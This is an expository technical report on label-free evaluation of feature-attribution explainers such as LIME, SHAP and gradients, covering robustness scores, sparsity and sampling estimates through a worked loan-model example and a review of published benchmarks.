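# Measuring explanation quality without labels: robustness to small input changes and the share of non-zero weights

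## What is being scored, and what "label-free" means

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that studies why models give the outputs they do. A large model may carry out billions of operations to produce one answer, too many for anyone to follow. Researchers have therefore written separate programs, called explainers, that take a model and one input and return a short account of what in the input mattered. Popular explainers such as LIME and SHAP return one number for each input feature. A feature is one piece of the input, such as a word in a text or an applicant's income.

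*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives an example where such a list was useful. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of held-out posts. The explanation of a single post put weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that its accuracy did not reveal.

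An explainer's mistakes are harder to catch than a classifier's. We can compare a classifier's answers with the true ones, but there is usually no true explanation to compare an explainer's output with. We can still measure how much the explanation's weights change when the input changes slightly, and how many of them are not zero.

### From an output to a vector of weights

A model f turns an input x with d features into a number f(x), for instance the probability that a borrower repays. The explainer returns a vector of d weights, one per feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this as distributing credit or blame for the prediction among the features. A positive weight counts towards the output and a negative one against it, though some explainers give only the size of each weight, without a sign. Explanations can also be if-then rules or similar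 training examples, but those need other measurements, so "explanation" below means the vector of weights.

An invented model will serve as an illustration. A lender scores applicants on five features: savings, income, age, years at the current address and number of credit cards. The score is

$$f = 2\cdot\max(\text{savings},\ \text{income})$$

with both amounts in tens of thousands of dollars. The other three features have no effect. An applicant with savings of 5 and income of 4 scores 10.

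The simplest explainer is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes and the others stay fixed. Computing it for a neural network takes a single backward pass through the layers. For images, it is usually displayed as a heatmap, or saliency map (Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas, 2021, *LioNets*). In the loan model, when savings exceed income, one more unit of savings adds 2 to the score and one more unit of income adds nothing, so the gradient is (2, 0, 0, 0, 0). When income is larger, the gradient is (0, 2, 0, 0, 0). When the two are equal, the function has a kink and no gradient exists.

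LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, uses only the model's outputs. It makes thousands of variants of the input by switching random features off, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the results. The fit weights each variant z by $\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where D is the distance from the input x to z and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The fitted coefficients are the explanation. To limit their number, LIME first picks K features and then fits coefficients for those alone, so every other feature gets exactly zero. Mollas and colleagues note that for tables of numbers, LIME instead generates the variants from statistics of the training data. For the loan applicant, the result would depend on σ. If savings exceed income in every variant that carries weight, the fit recovers (2, 0, 0, 0, 0). If σ is large enough to include variants with more income than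 savings, both features get a positive coefficient, provided K is at least 2.

SHAP uses a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to features. The features join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in output when it joins. Its weight is the average of that credit over all possible orders:

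$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all features and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. To keep the loan example simple, suppose a missing amount counts as zero. If savings is added first, it raises the score from 0 to 10, and income then adds nothing. If income is added first, it raises the score to 8, and savings adds the remaining 2. The averages are 6 for savings and 4 for income, so the explanation is (6, 4, 0, 0, 0).

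Those weights add up to the score by design. Lundberg and Lee proved that only the Shapley rule satisfies this requirement and two others: a missing feature gets no weight, and a feature's weight never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also showed that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values if one changes how much each variant counts and drops the penalty on complexity. SHAP therefore has no built-in cap on the number of non-zero weights, which matters when measuring their share.

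### Why there is rarely a correct explanation

The gradient and SHAP gave different vectors for the same applicant and formula, and explainers also disagree on real models. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, ran four explainers on a patient whom a neural network had classed as diabetic. SHAP gave body mass index a negative weight, as evidence against diabetes. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input, gave it a positive weight. Sarpong and Commey cite a larger comparison by Krishna and colleagues, across six explainers and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

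A natural way to settle such conflicts is to look up the right answer, the "ground truth". *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that are really responsible for the outcome in the data, such as savings if they help people repay, from the features that move the model's output, whether or not the model has learned anything true. Either could count as the right answer, but an explanation of a model has to match the second. *Faithfulness*, also called fidelity, is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computes. If a lender's model uses only postcodes, an explanation that puts all its weight on the postcode is faithful, even if the model is bad.

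Nobody can read the workings of a trained network directly, as they can with the loan formula. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that uncovering those workings is arguably the purpose of explainers, so we can hardly expect to know them in advance. Removing a feature to see what happens is complicated because something has to replace it, and the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data.

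Even when the formula is fully known, different explanations can all be correct. The gradient, (2, 0, 0, 0, 0), correctly gives the effect of a little more savings. SHAP's (6, 4, 0, 0, 0) correctly divides up the score relative to an applicant who has nothing. Relative to an applicant who has 3 of each, the Shapley weights are (3, 1, 0, 0, 0), which is also correct. Sarpong and Commey conclude that the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, because every explainer builds in choices like these. That is convincing for conflicts like this one, but an explanation can still be wrong. A weight on age, for example, would be wrong under all three readings.

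Researchers have tried several substitutes for a known correct explanation. One is human judgement. Annotators mark the words that justify a label (their "rationale"), and an explanation scores well if it picks the same words. This tests whether the explanation looks plausible to people, but the model may have used other words entirely. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) checked human rationales against models on six datasets. The marked words did not reliably account for the model's prediction, and the results varied greatly from model to model. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) still chose between two faithfulness scores by which correlated better with agreement with human rationales. The paper's own score did better on four of five datasets and tied on the fifth, for each of two language models. This is decent evidence that the score reflects people's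 reasons, but weak evidence that it reflects the model's.

For linear models, some benchmarks use the coefficients as the correct explanation. Rawal and colleagues object that the coefficients are the same for every input, so the comparison favours an explainer that gives every input the same weights. SHAP would also fail this test, even when computed correctly. On a linear model with independent features, its weight for a feature is the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average, so an applicant with exactly average income gets an income weight of zero, however large the coefficient.

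According to *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a textbook chapter, only simulated data can yield anything resembling a ground truth, because the experimenter builds the data and can remove a feature without side effects. An explainer that passes a test on simulated data may still fail on a deployed model.

### Two meanings of "label-free"

"Label-free" can refer to missing class labels or to a missing correct explanation. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, mean class labels. Their models turn an input into a representation, a list of internal numbers that is useful for, say, clustering, and no single number in it means anything to the user. Most explainers need one output to explain, so Crabbé and van der Schaar construct one:

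$$g_x(\tilde x)=\langle f(x), f(\tilde x)\rangle$$

The function g is the inner product of the representations of the input x and any other input x̃. LIME, SHAP or the gradient can then explain g as if it were an ordinary output, but this doesn't show whether the resulting weights are any good. Rawal and colleagues aim to assess that without having the correct explanation.

A score can require class labels or reference explanations without requiring both. Comparing an explanation with the words annotators marked requires a reference explanation for every input, but no class labels. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a test called remove-and-retrain, in which the experimenter overwrites the pixels that the explainer ranked highest, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures how far accuracy falls. This test requires true labels to measure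 accuracy, but no reference explanations. Below, "label-free" means that a score requires neither class labels nor reference explanations.

Labels can also enter through the code, in the choice of which output to explain. Crabbé and van der Schaar observe that people explaining a classifier typically pick the output for the true class if they know it, and otherwise the output for the predicted class. A label-free evaluation has to use the predicted class.

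The non-zero fraction is the number of non-zero weights divided by the number of all weights, so computing it requires only the vector. An auditor could compute it from a log of old explanations, even if the model is no longer available. Measuring robustness requires new explanations at many nearby inputs, so the auditor must be able to run both the model and the explainer, which can be slow. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that explaining one prediction of Inception, an image classifier, took around ten minutes. At that rate, explaining fifty neighbours of a single image would take more than eight hours.

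Some faithfulness scores are also label-free. They check the explanation against the model's own outputs, which take only computing time to obtain. If the explanation can itself make predictions, as LIME's linear model can, one can measure the average gap between its predictions and the model's. Otherwise, one can remove features from the input. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models, measures how much the model's confidence drops without the words that the explanation picked out (comprehensiveness) and whether those words alone are enough for the prediction (sufficiency). *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar pair of tests to images, changing the input gradually. AXE, the score that Rawal and colleagues propose, measures how well the top-ranked features alone predict the model's outputs on real data,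 without altering the inputs. Robustness and the non-zero fraction are label-free too, but unlike these scores, neither compares the weights with what the model does.

### One property, several names

Subhash and colleagues at Harvard collected the formulas that machine-learning papers use for properties of explanations, and found the same property under different names and different properties under the same name. For example, "robustness" in one paper is called "stability" or even "fidelity" in others. They sorted nearly all the formulas into four groups: robustness, faithfulness, complexity, and homogeneity, which is whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people. The table shows how this report uses the terms from here on.

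| Term | Other names in the literature | Other things those names can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness: how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly | Stability, continuity, low sensitivity | How steady the model's own output is |
| Sparsity: having few non-zero weights | Compactness, low complexity | How evenly the weight is spread; how long the explainer takes to run |
| Faithfulness: how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computes | Fidelity | Robustness, in some papers |
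| Comprehensibility: how easily a person can understand and use the explanation | Understandability, low complexity | The size of the explanation |

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) made an early case for robustness in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. Someone who uses an explanation to predict how the model behaves around an input needs the explanation to hold at least in a small neighbourhood of that input. Robustness is not quite the same as continuity, because an explanation that jumps abruptly between two neighbouring inputs can still be robust if the jump is small.

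"Sensitivity" is the most confusing term because it is used in three ways. High sensitivity to input changes is usually a fault in an explanation. But *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) also uses the term for tests that change the model's parameters. In those tests a large change in the explanation is good, because explanation weights that stay the same after someone scrambles the model can't depend much on what it learned. In Sarpong and Commey's list of axioms, sensitivity is the rule that a feature which changes the prediction must get a non-zero weight.

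Readers also need to check whether a higher score is better or worse. The formula that Mollas and colleagues print for "robustness" gives a higher number for a less robust explanation, and the Harvard survey's "local-stability" rises as stability gets worse.

Measuring sparsity risks mistaking a count of non-zero weights for a measure of understanding. *Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2022) calls this count "complexity" and treats a lower number as a more comprehensible explanation. Subhash and colleagues define complexity as the mental effort an explanation takes, but concede that the formulas measure notions of size. The count is also the same for every reader, while Ribeiro and colleagues, whose own method caps the number of weights, say that interpretability depends on the audience. They say a machine-learning practitioner may cope with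 a small Bayesian network where a layperson would prefer a few weighted features.

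## How to compute a robustness score

To compute a robustness score, an evaluator has to decide which changes to make to the input, how to compare the explanations before and after a change, how to combine many comparisons into one score, and how to estimate that score with limited computing time. These decisions can greatly change the score. In the example below, the same model, applicant and explainer get a score of 200 if the lender records money in tens of thousands of dollars and 2 if it records money in thousands.

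The applicant is a borderline case for the invented lender, whose model returns twice the larger of savings and income. Savings are 4.51 and income is 4.49, in tens of thousands of dollars, so the output is 9.02 and the gradient is (2, 0, 0, 0, 0). The gap is only $200, so if savings fall by slightly more than $100 and income rises by the same amount, income becomes the larger. The gradient then changes to (0, 2, 0, 0, 0), although the output drops only to about 9.00.

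### Which changes to make to the input

The easiest option is to add random noise. The evaluator picks a radius r and draws new inputs at random from within r of the original. This works with any explainer and imitates rounding errors or camera noise reasonably well.

The region that a radius r covers depends on how the evaluator measures distance. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the region is a ball. Many evaluations instead let each feature vary independently by up to r, which gives a box. The difference is small for two features, but an image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. With r = 0.1, the corners of the box are 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the centre, 28 times as far as the edge of the ball.

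Units cause a similar problem. Noise of 0.1 means $1,000 in savings, but about five weeks of age and a tenth of a credit card. Rescaling the features makes the sizes comparable, but the number of credit cards must still be whole. In the loan example, therefore, only savings and income will vary, within a ball of radius 0.1.

Random noise is a poor way to find the most damaging change. In an image with 784 pixels, a random step typically moves only about 1/28 of its length in any one chosen direction, so it will rarely point in the direction that changes the explanation fastest. Someone trying to manipulate an explanation would search for that direction. Subhash and colleagues describe attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues in which the attacker searches for a tiny change to an image that takes as much weight as possible off the pixels that originally ranked highest, or puts it on a region of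 the attacker's choice. On a medical scan, this could draw attention away from a tumour without visibly altering the image or changing the predicted class. If manipulation is a realistic worry, the evaluator should run such a worst-case search as well. If the only worry is everyday noise, a worst-case search will give too pessimistic a result.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want the input changes to be small enough that the prediction hardly changes, but their formula doesn't require this. So it makes sense to also record the model's output at every neighbour and report cases where the predicted class changed separately. In the loan example, the output can't change by more than 0.2 within the radius.

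Adding noise to categorical data makes no sense. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had this problem with COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants and their predicted risk of reoffending, so they compared real people with each other, using a test set of about 600. Every input is then realistic, and the method needs only about 600 explanations. Adding 50 noisy copies of each person would bring the total to about 30,600.

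They rightly call this version weaker. It can only reveal a jump if the dataset contains people on both sides of it, and a person with no close neighbours gets no score. The radius also needs to be chosen carefully. If the dataset codes each category as 0 or 1, two people who differ in one category are at least 1 apart, so a radius of 0.1 only pairs people whose categories are all identical. Counting the categories in which two people differ would be a better distance.

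One can also make changes that should not matter at all. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, used models whose output stays exactly the same under certain changes. One of them classifies heartbeats from electrocardiograms with 187 time steps. If the recording shifts in time, with whatever falls off the end reappearing at the start, the network gives the same answer. The weights of a faithful explanation should therefore shift by the same number of steps. The name for this property is equivariance, and the score for it is

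$$\mathrm{Equiv}(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} s\bigl(\phi(gx),\ g\,\phi(x)\bigr)$$

Here φ(x) is the explanation of x, G is the set of changes, gx is the changed input, gφ(x) is the original explanation changed in the same way, and s is a measure of similarity. A perfect score is 1.

The great advantage of this test is that the correct score is known. If the model is exactly invariant, any equivariance score below 1 is due to the explainer. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede that no single value of their score is ideal, so they can only use it to compare explainers with each other. However, few models are exactly invariant. Crabbé and van der Schaar exclude tabular data, which usually has no such symmetry, and warn that an explainer that passes on an invariant model may fail on one that is only approximately invariant. An evaluator should first check that the model's outputs are equal for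 the original and transformed inputs.

The loan model is symmetric in savings and income, so swapping their values leaves its output unchanged. The swap also exchanges the gradient's two weights, which gives the gradient a perfect equivariance score of 1. But the same gradient flips completely when savings and income change by $100 in opposite directions, so a perfect equivariance score doesn't mean an explanation is robust to noise.

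### How to compare two explanations

Euclidean distance is the usual choice. Between (2, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0, 0) it is √(2² + 2²) = 2√2, or about 2.83. It depends on both the direction and the size of the weights, so it also depends on the explainer's scale.

Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, as the two gradients are. It doesn't depend on scale, so if every weight shrank to a hundredth of its value, the cosine similarity between the old and new weights would still be 1.

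Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, rescaled every explanation to length 1 before taking the Euclidean distance. This looks like a compromise, but for vectors a and b of length 1,

$$\|a-b\|=\sqrt{2-2\cos(a,b)}$$

so it contains exactly the same information as the cosine. The two gradients are then √2, or 1.41, apart, and no two explanations can be more than 2 apart.

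If people will read the explanation as a ranking, it may be better to compare rankings, using a rank correlation such as Spearman's or Kendall's. These also ignore scale, but they are sensitive to trivial changes. If weights of 2.00 and 1.99 become 1.99 and 2.00, the two features swap ranks. In an image, most of the ranking is the order of thousands of pixels with almost no weight. The evaluator also has to decide how to rank negative weights. Subhash and colleagues rank features from the largest weight to the smallest, which puts strong evidence against the output last. Ranking by absolute value would put it near the top.

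Many interfaces show only the few most important features. For these, one can count how many of the top k features appear in both explanations. The top feature for the loan applicant changes from savings to income, so the overlap for k = 1 is zero. For k = 2, the count can mislead because each gradient has only one non-zero weight and the other four features tie for second place. Code that breaks ties by column order will pick income as the runner-up before the flip and savings after it. Both top-two lists then contain savings and income, so the code reports perfect overlap even though the two explanations give non-zero weight to different features. Sparse explanations have many such ties, so only features with non-zero weights should be eligible for the top k.

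### How to combine the comparisons into one score

Yeh and colleagues defined max-sensitivity as the largest change in the explanation anywhere within the radius:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x)=\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\|$$

For the gradient of the loan model, this is 2.83. Max-sensitivity ignores how far the input has to move within the radius before the explanation changes, so an explanation that changes abruptly after a tiny step gets the same score as one that changes by the same amount gradually over the whole radius.

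The local Lipschitz estimate, from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, divides by the distance:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{0<\|y-x\|\le r}\frac{\|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\|}{\|y-x\|}$$

The nearest point at which savings and income are equal is 0.02/√2 = 0.014 away, and the gradient flips just beyond it. The ratio is therefore 2.83/0.014, or about 200. It approaches 200 without reaching it, because the gradient doesn't exist exactly at the tie. Sarpong and Commey cover such cases by defining max-sensitivity as a supremum, the smallest number that no value exceeds, instead of a maximum.

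For any gap δ between savings and income, the jump is 2√2 and the distance to it is δ/√2, so the ratio is 4/δ. At a gap of $20 it is 2,000, and it grows without limit as the gap closes. The same thing happens in real networks. Many use ReLU units, which return the larger of zero and their input and so have a kink much like the loan model's. Yeh and colleagues point out that the Lipschitz ratio of a gradient explanation can be unbounded in such networks, while max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the weights do. The two scores are related by

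$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x)\le r\,\hat L(x)$$

but for the loan applicant this only says that 2.83 is at most 20.

Because the ratios are unbounded, it is also safer to summarize the Lipschitz estimate over a test set with a median than with an average. If applicants' gaps are spread evenly around zero, the average of 4/δ has no finite value, and a larger test set will tend to give a higher average because it contains closer ties.

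Both scores depend on the single worst neighbour. To avoid this, one can average over neighbours instead. Subhash and colleagues credit the following formula, average sensitivity, to Bhatt and colleagues (2020):

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\mathrm{avg}}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\bigl[\ell(\phi(y),\phi(x))\bigr]$$

The distribution p determines how to draw the neighbours, for instance evenly from the ball, and ℓ is any measure of distance between explanations. The next table gives all three scores for the gradient at three applicants who differ only in the gap.

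| Gap between savings and income | Neighbours for which the gradient flips | Max-sensitivity | Local Lipschitz estimate | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 ($200) | 41% | 2.83 | 200 | 1.16 |
| 0.13 ($1,300) | 1.4% | 2.83 | 31 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 ($2,000) | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Max-sensitivity is the same for the first two applicants, although the first has about thirty times as many bad neighbours. Average sensitivity distinguishes them, but an average of 0.04 could also come from a harmless change of 0.04 everywhere. For the second applicant, it comes from about one neighbour in seventy, for whom the explanation is completely reversed. The scores also depend heavily on the radius. The applicant in the last row is 0.14 from the nearest tie, slightly too far for a radius of 0.1 to include.

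These three scores allow a fair comparison between explainers only if the explanations are on the same scale. Suppose a second explainer returns the gradient with every weight multiplied by ten. It gives the user the same information, but the first applicant's max-sensitivity rises to 28.3 and the Lipschitz estimate to 2,000.

For this explainer, the ratio also depends on the input's units, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call their ratio unitless. If the lender records money in thousands of dollars, the gradient's non-zero weight becomes 0.2, the jump becomes 0.28 and the distance to the tie becomes 0.14, so the ratio is 2 instead of 200.

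SHAP gives a more realistic comparison. If we again count a missing amount as zero, its explanation for the first applicant is (4.53, 4.49, 0, 0, 0). These weights change smoothly even when income overtakes savings, and the max-sensitivity is 0.23, about a twelfth of the gradient's. To account for SHAP's larger weights, we can divide each max-sensitivity by the length of the original explanation. This gives 0.036 for SHAP and 1.41 for the gradient, which is about forty times as high.

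Agarwal and colleagues (2022) proposed relative stability to solve the problem of scale. As Subhash and colleagues give it, the formula is

$$\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\ \frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(y)}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{x-y}{x}\right\|,\ \epsilon\right)}$$

The formula does the inner divisions feature by feature, so it compares the percentage change in the weights with the percentage change in the input. Multiplying all weights by ten no longer changes the score, and neither does changing the units of the input. The small constant ε prevents division by zero when x and y are the same.

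It does not, however, solve the problem of weights that are zero. The applicant's income weight goes from 0 to 2, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. A programmer can add a small constant to the weights as well, but then the constant determines the result. With a constant of 0.001, the income weight changes by a factor of 2,000. As it stands, the formula is unusable for sparse explanations, including any from LIME with a cap on the number of features. Dividing by the length of the whole vector, as in the comparison with SHAP, avoids this problem unless every weight is zero.

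Agarwal and colleagues also define a version that divides by the change in the network's internal representation of the input instead of the change in the input itself. This helps if two inputs look alike but the network processes them very differently. It requires access to the model's internals, though Subhash and colleagues suggest using the model's outputs when that access is unavailable.

All of these formulas can be gamed, because an explainer that returns the same vector for every input gets the best possible score on each of them. Yeh and colleagues note this for max-sensitivity, where the best possible score is zero.

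### How to estimate the score

A ball contains infinitely many neighbours, and the evaluator can only explain some of them. The simplest way to estimate max-sensitivity is to draw neighbours at random and take the largest change in the explanation. This gives a lower bound on the true maximum, because the sample may miss the worst neighbour.

Yeh and colleagues consider max-sensitivity attractive mainly because random sampling can estimate it robustly. That is true for the applicant with a gap of 0.02, whose gradient flips for 41% of neighbours, so ten samples will include at least one flip more than 99% of the time. But for the applicant with a gap of 0.13, ten samples will miss every flip 87% of the time, and fifty samples will do so half of the time. An evaluator who misses them all would report a perfect score of 0 when the true value is 2.83.

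Average sensitivity is easier to estimate than maximum sensitivity. Ten samples give only a rough figure for one applicant, but that figure is right on average, so the errors tend to cancel out over a large test set. A sampled maximum is never higher than the true maximum, so its errors are all underestimates and don't cancel out.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also benefit from averaging. Some of their models allow more than 10³² reorderings of the input, and they sampled 50. They calculate that with 1,000 test inputs, the chance that the overall average is off by more than 0.02 is below one in 10,000. But for a single input with 50 samples, the same inequality only guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the error is below 0.38.

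Random sampling works badly for the Lipschitz estimate because the ratio is highest just beyond the nearest tie, where few samples land. For the applicant whose true value is 200, fifty samples have only about a 55% chance of finding a ratio of at least 100. The problem gets worse with more features. Noise of up to 0.1 on each of 784 pixels nearly always adds up to a distance of about 1.6, so almost no samples are close neighbours.

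A search uses earlier results to choose which neighbour to try next. If the explanation is a smooth function of the input, the evaluator can compute which direction changes it fastest and follow that direction. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) did this in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, for networks that produce their own explanations as part of making a prediction. This method does not work directly when the explanation is the gradient of a ReLU network, because that gradient is constant between kinks and gives no information about where the next jump is. The evaluator can instead search on a smoothed copy of the network, then check the resulting neighbour on the original.

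LIME and SHAP provide no such direction, and each explanation takes a lot of computation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation for these methods, which fits a statistical model to the ratios found so far and uses it to choose the next neighbour to try. They allowed 200 evaluations for most explainers in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP.

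A shorter search will usually find a smaller maximum, so unequal budgets like these can make an explainer look more robust than it is. Here, the shorter search favoured LIME and SHAP, but the paper still found explainers of their kind less robust, so the bias doesn't undermine its conclusion. If it had found LIME and SHAP more robust, that would have been very weak evidence. In the work on self-explaining networks, the proposed method was tested with the gradient-based search, which is probably the stronger one, so any bias should again run against the conclusion that this method was the most robust.

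A search also gives only a lower bound. An upper bound requires knowledge of the model. Yeh and colleagues show that if the model's curvature is at most L throughout the ball, the max-sensitivity of its gradient is at most L times r. The curvature is infinite at a kink, so this bound doesn't help with the loan model or with ReLU networks. In practice, you can double the number of samples and see whether the score still rises. If it does, the first score was too low. If it doesn't, that is encouraging but doesn't prove the score is right, as the applicant with the gap of 0.13 shows.

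Some explainers add noise of their own. For example, LIME generates its variants at random, so two runs on the same input can give different weights. The evaluator should run it twice on the unchanged input to measure this difference. The noise matters most for the Lipschitz estimate, because a difference of 0.1 between runs becomes a ratio of 100 when the neighbour is 0.001 away.

### What published evaluations choose

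The settings below come from two early papers, Crabbé and van der Schaar's, and a recent benchmark, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*.

| Evaluation | Changes to the input | Comparison | Summary | Estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | Up to 0.1 per feature; real neighbours for COMPAS | Euclidean | Largest ratio | Search with 200 evaluations, or 40 for LIME and SHAP |
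| Yeh and colleagues | Up to 0.1 per feature | Euclidean, after rescaling to length 1 | Maximum | 50 random samples |
| Crabbé and van der Schaar | Shifts, rotations and reorderings | Cosine | Average | All changes, or 50 at random |
| Saifullah and colleagues | Up to 0.02 per feature | Euclidean | Maximum and average | 10 random samples |

DocXEval tests 13 explainers on models that process documents such as forms and receipts. Its robustness test is similar to the one from 2019 but uses a smaller radius and a fifth of the samples. For text, it adds the noise to the lists of numbers that represent the words, because a number like 0.02 can't be added to a word itself. The low number of samples is understandable, since each score takes eleven explanations and in some tasks the model labels every word of a document, so every word needs its own explanation.

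Saifullah and colleagues found that the maximum and the average ranked the explainers similarly. This doesn't show that the average is a good substitute for the worst case, because the maximum of ten random samples is itself a poor measure of the worst case. Ten samples would usually miss a flip that affects 1.4% of neighbours, so the two scores could agree without either reflecting it. The benchmark contains no worst-case search, so its results also don't show which explainers would withstand deliberate manipulation.

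DocXEval ranks the explainers separately for each combination of dataset and model and then averages the ranks, so that a dataset with large scores doesn't dominate the result. This doesn't correct for differences in scale between explainers. An explainer that multiplied all its weights by ten would drop in every ranking. The paper's formula for max-sensitivity doesn't rescale the explanations, but the code may, since it adapts an implementation from Captum, an open-source library. It is worth checking the code before relying on the robustness rankings.

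## Finding the cause of a bad robustness score

When an explanation changes a lot after a small change to the input, the cause may be the model, the explainer or the test. The model may behave differently at the new input. The explainer may vary more than the model does, or it may be random, in which case it could have given different weights for the unchanged input too. Or the evaluator may have tested an input unlike any real data. A larger sample reduces randomness but doesn't help if the model changes abruptly, so it makes sense to find the cause before replacing anything.

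The table gives a check for each cause. It starts with randomness and unrealistic inputs because either would distort the other two checks.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer is random | Rerun it on the unchanged input | The reruns differ about as much as explanations of different inputs |
| The changed inputs are unrealistic | Repeat the test with realistic changes of the same size | The score improves greatly |
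| The explainer varies more than the model | Run it on a linear model | The weights change more than the linear formula implies |
| The model behaves differently | Compare its outputs and gradients at the two inputs | The output or the gradient changes along with the explanation |

### An early result with several possible causes

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran the worst-case search described earlier on seven explainers: LIME, SHAP, the gradient, Integrated Gradients, the gradient multiplied by the input, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and occlusion. LRP passes the output back through the network layer by layer, while occlusion covers parts of the input and records how the output changes. The search allowed changes of up to 0.1 per feature and used fewer calls for LIME and SHAP than for the rest.

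The first experiments used an invented dataset with two features. LIME and SHAP gave stable weights for a linear classifier, but for a small neural network the weights varied considerably between neighbouring inputs. On standard tabular datasets, the model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Only LIME and SHAP could be tested on it, because the other explainers need access to a network's internals. In one example from the Boston housing data, two almost identical inputs got considerably different explanations.

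Adding random noise to MNIST digits barely changed the network's predicted probability, but the explanations varied, dramatically for LIME and occlusion. The worst-case search on 100 digits then affected all seven explainers, LIME the most. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the search took so much computation that it was run on only a few images. In one, a photograph of a bull mastiff, the altered version looked the same to the eye and the predicted probability moved only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient's heatmap was remarkably different.

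The paper concludes that most explainers are not robust, and that LIME and similar methods are worse than gradient-based explainers. But the poor results probably don't all have the same cause. Each tree in a random forest changes its output abruptly at certain thresholds, so the Boston explanations may have differed because the model's output did. LIME is random, and the paper reports no reruns on unchanged inputs, so noise may account for part of its poor result. The mastiff example uses the gradient, which has no randomness and is, by definition, the network's own rate of change, so the network did respond differently to the altered photograph. It remains unclear whether such a photograph would occur outside a test.

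### Rerun the explainer on the same input

LIME draws its variants at random. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) reports that a weight can differ between two calls in size or even in sign. SHAP is random when it has to sample the subsets of features instead of going through all of them. Going through all 1,024 subsets of ten features is manageable, but twenty features have more than a million.

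The reruns should imitate the score. If the score is the largest change over 50 neighbours, the right comparison is the largest change over 50 reruns on the original input, since the largest of 50 noisy numbers is well above a typical one. For average squared distances, one can subtract the noise directly. If the runs are independent,

$$\|\bar\phi(y)-\bar\phi(x)\|^2=\mathbb{E}\|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\|^2-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\|\phi(x)-\phi'(x)\|^2-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\|\phi(y)-\phi'(y)\|^2$$

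where φ and φ′ are separate runs and φ̄ is the average over many runs. Suppose the root-mean-square distance is 0.5 between runs on different inputs and 0.3 between runs on the same input. The real change is then √(0.25 − 0.09) = 0.4, so most of the score is genuine.

Fixing the random seed makes every rerun identical, but this only hides the noise. Another seed would still give other weights.

If the explainer is noisy, the top of its ranking may still be usable. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, estimate how far down a ranking stays reliable. They run the explainer 50 times on one input and estimate the distribution of each feature's weight. For two features with distributions p and q, they compute

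$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)}$$

The distance between two features' distributions is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number for which every pair among the top k features has a distance above a chosen threshold, here 0.9.

To see how strict that is, take two bell-shaped distributions with the same standard deviation σ and averages Δ apart. Conti and colleagues show that the distance is then

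$$d=\frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For d to reach 0.9, the averages must be about 2.7 standard deviations apart. At that gap, if the two weights vary independently, a single run puts them in the right order about 97% of the time.

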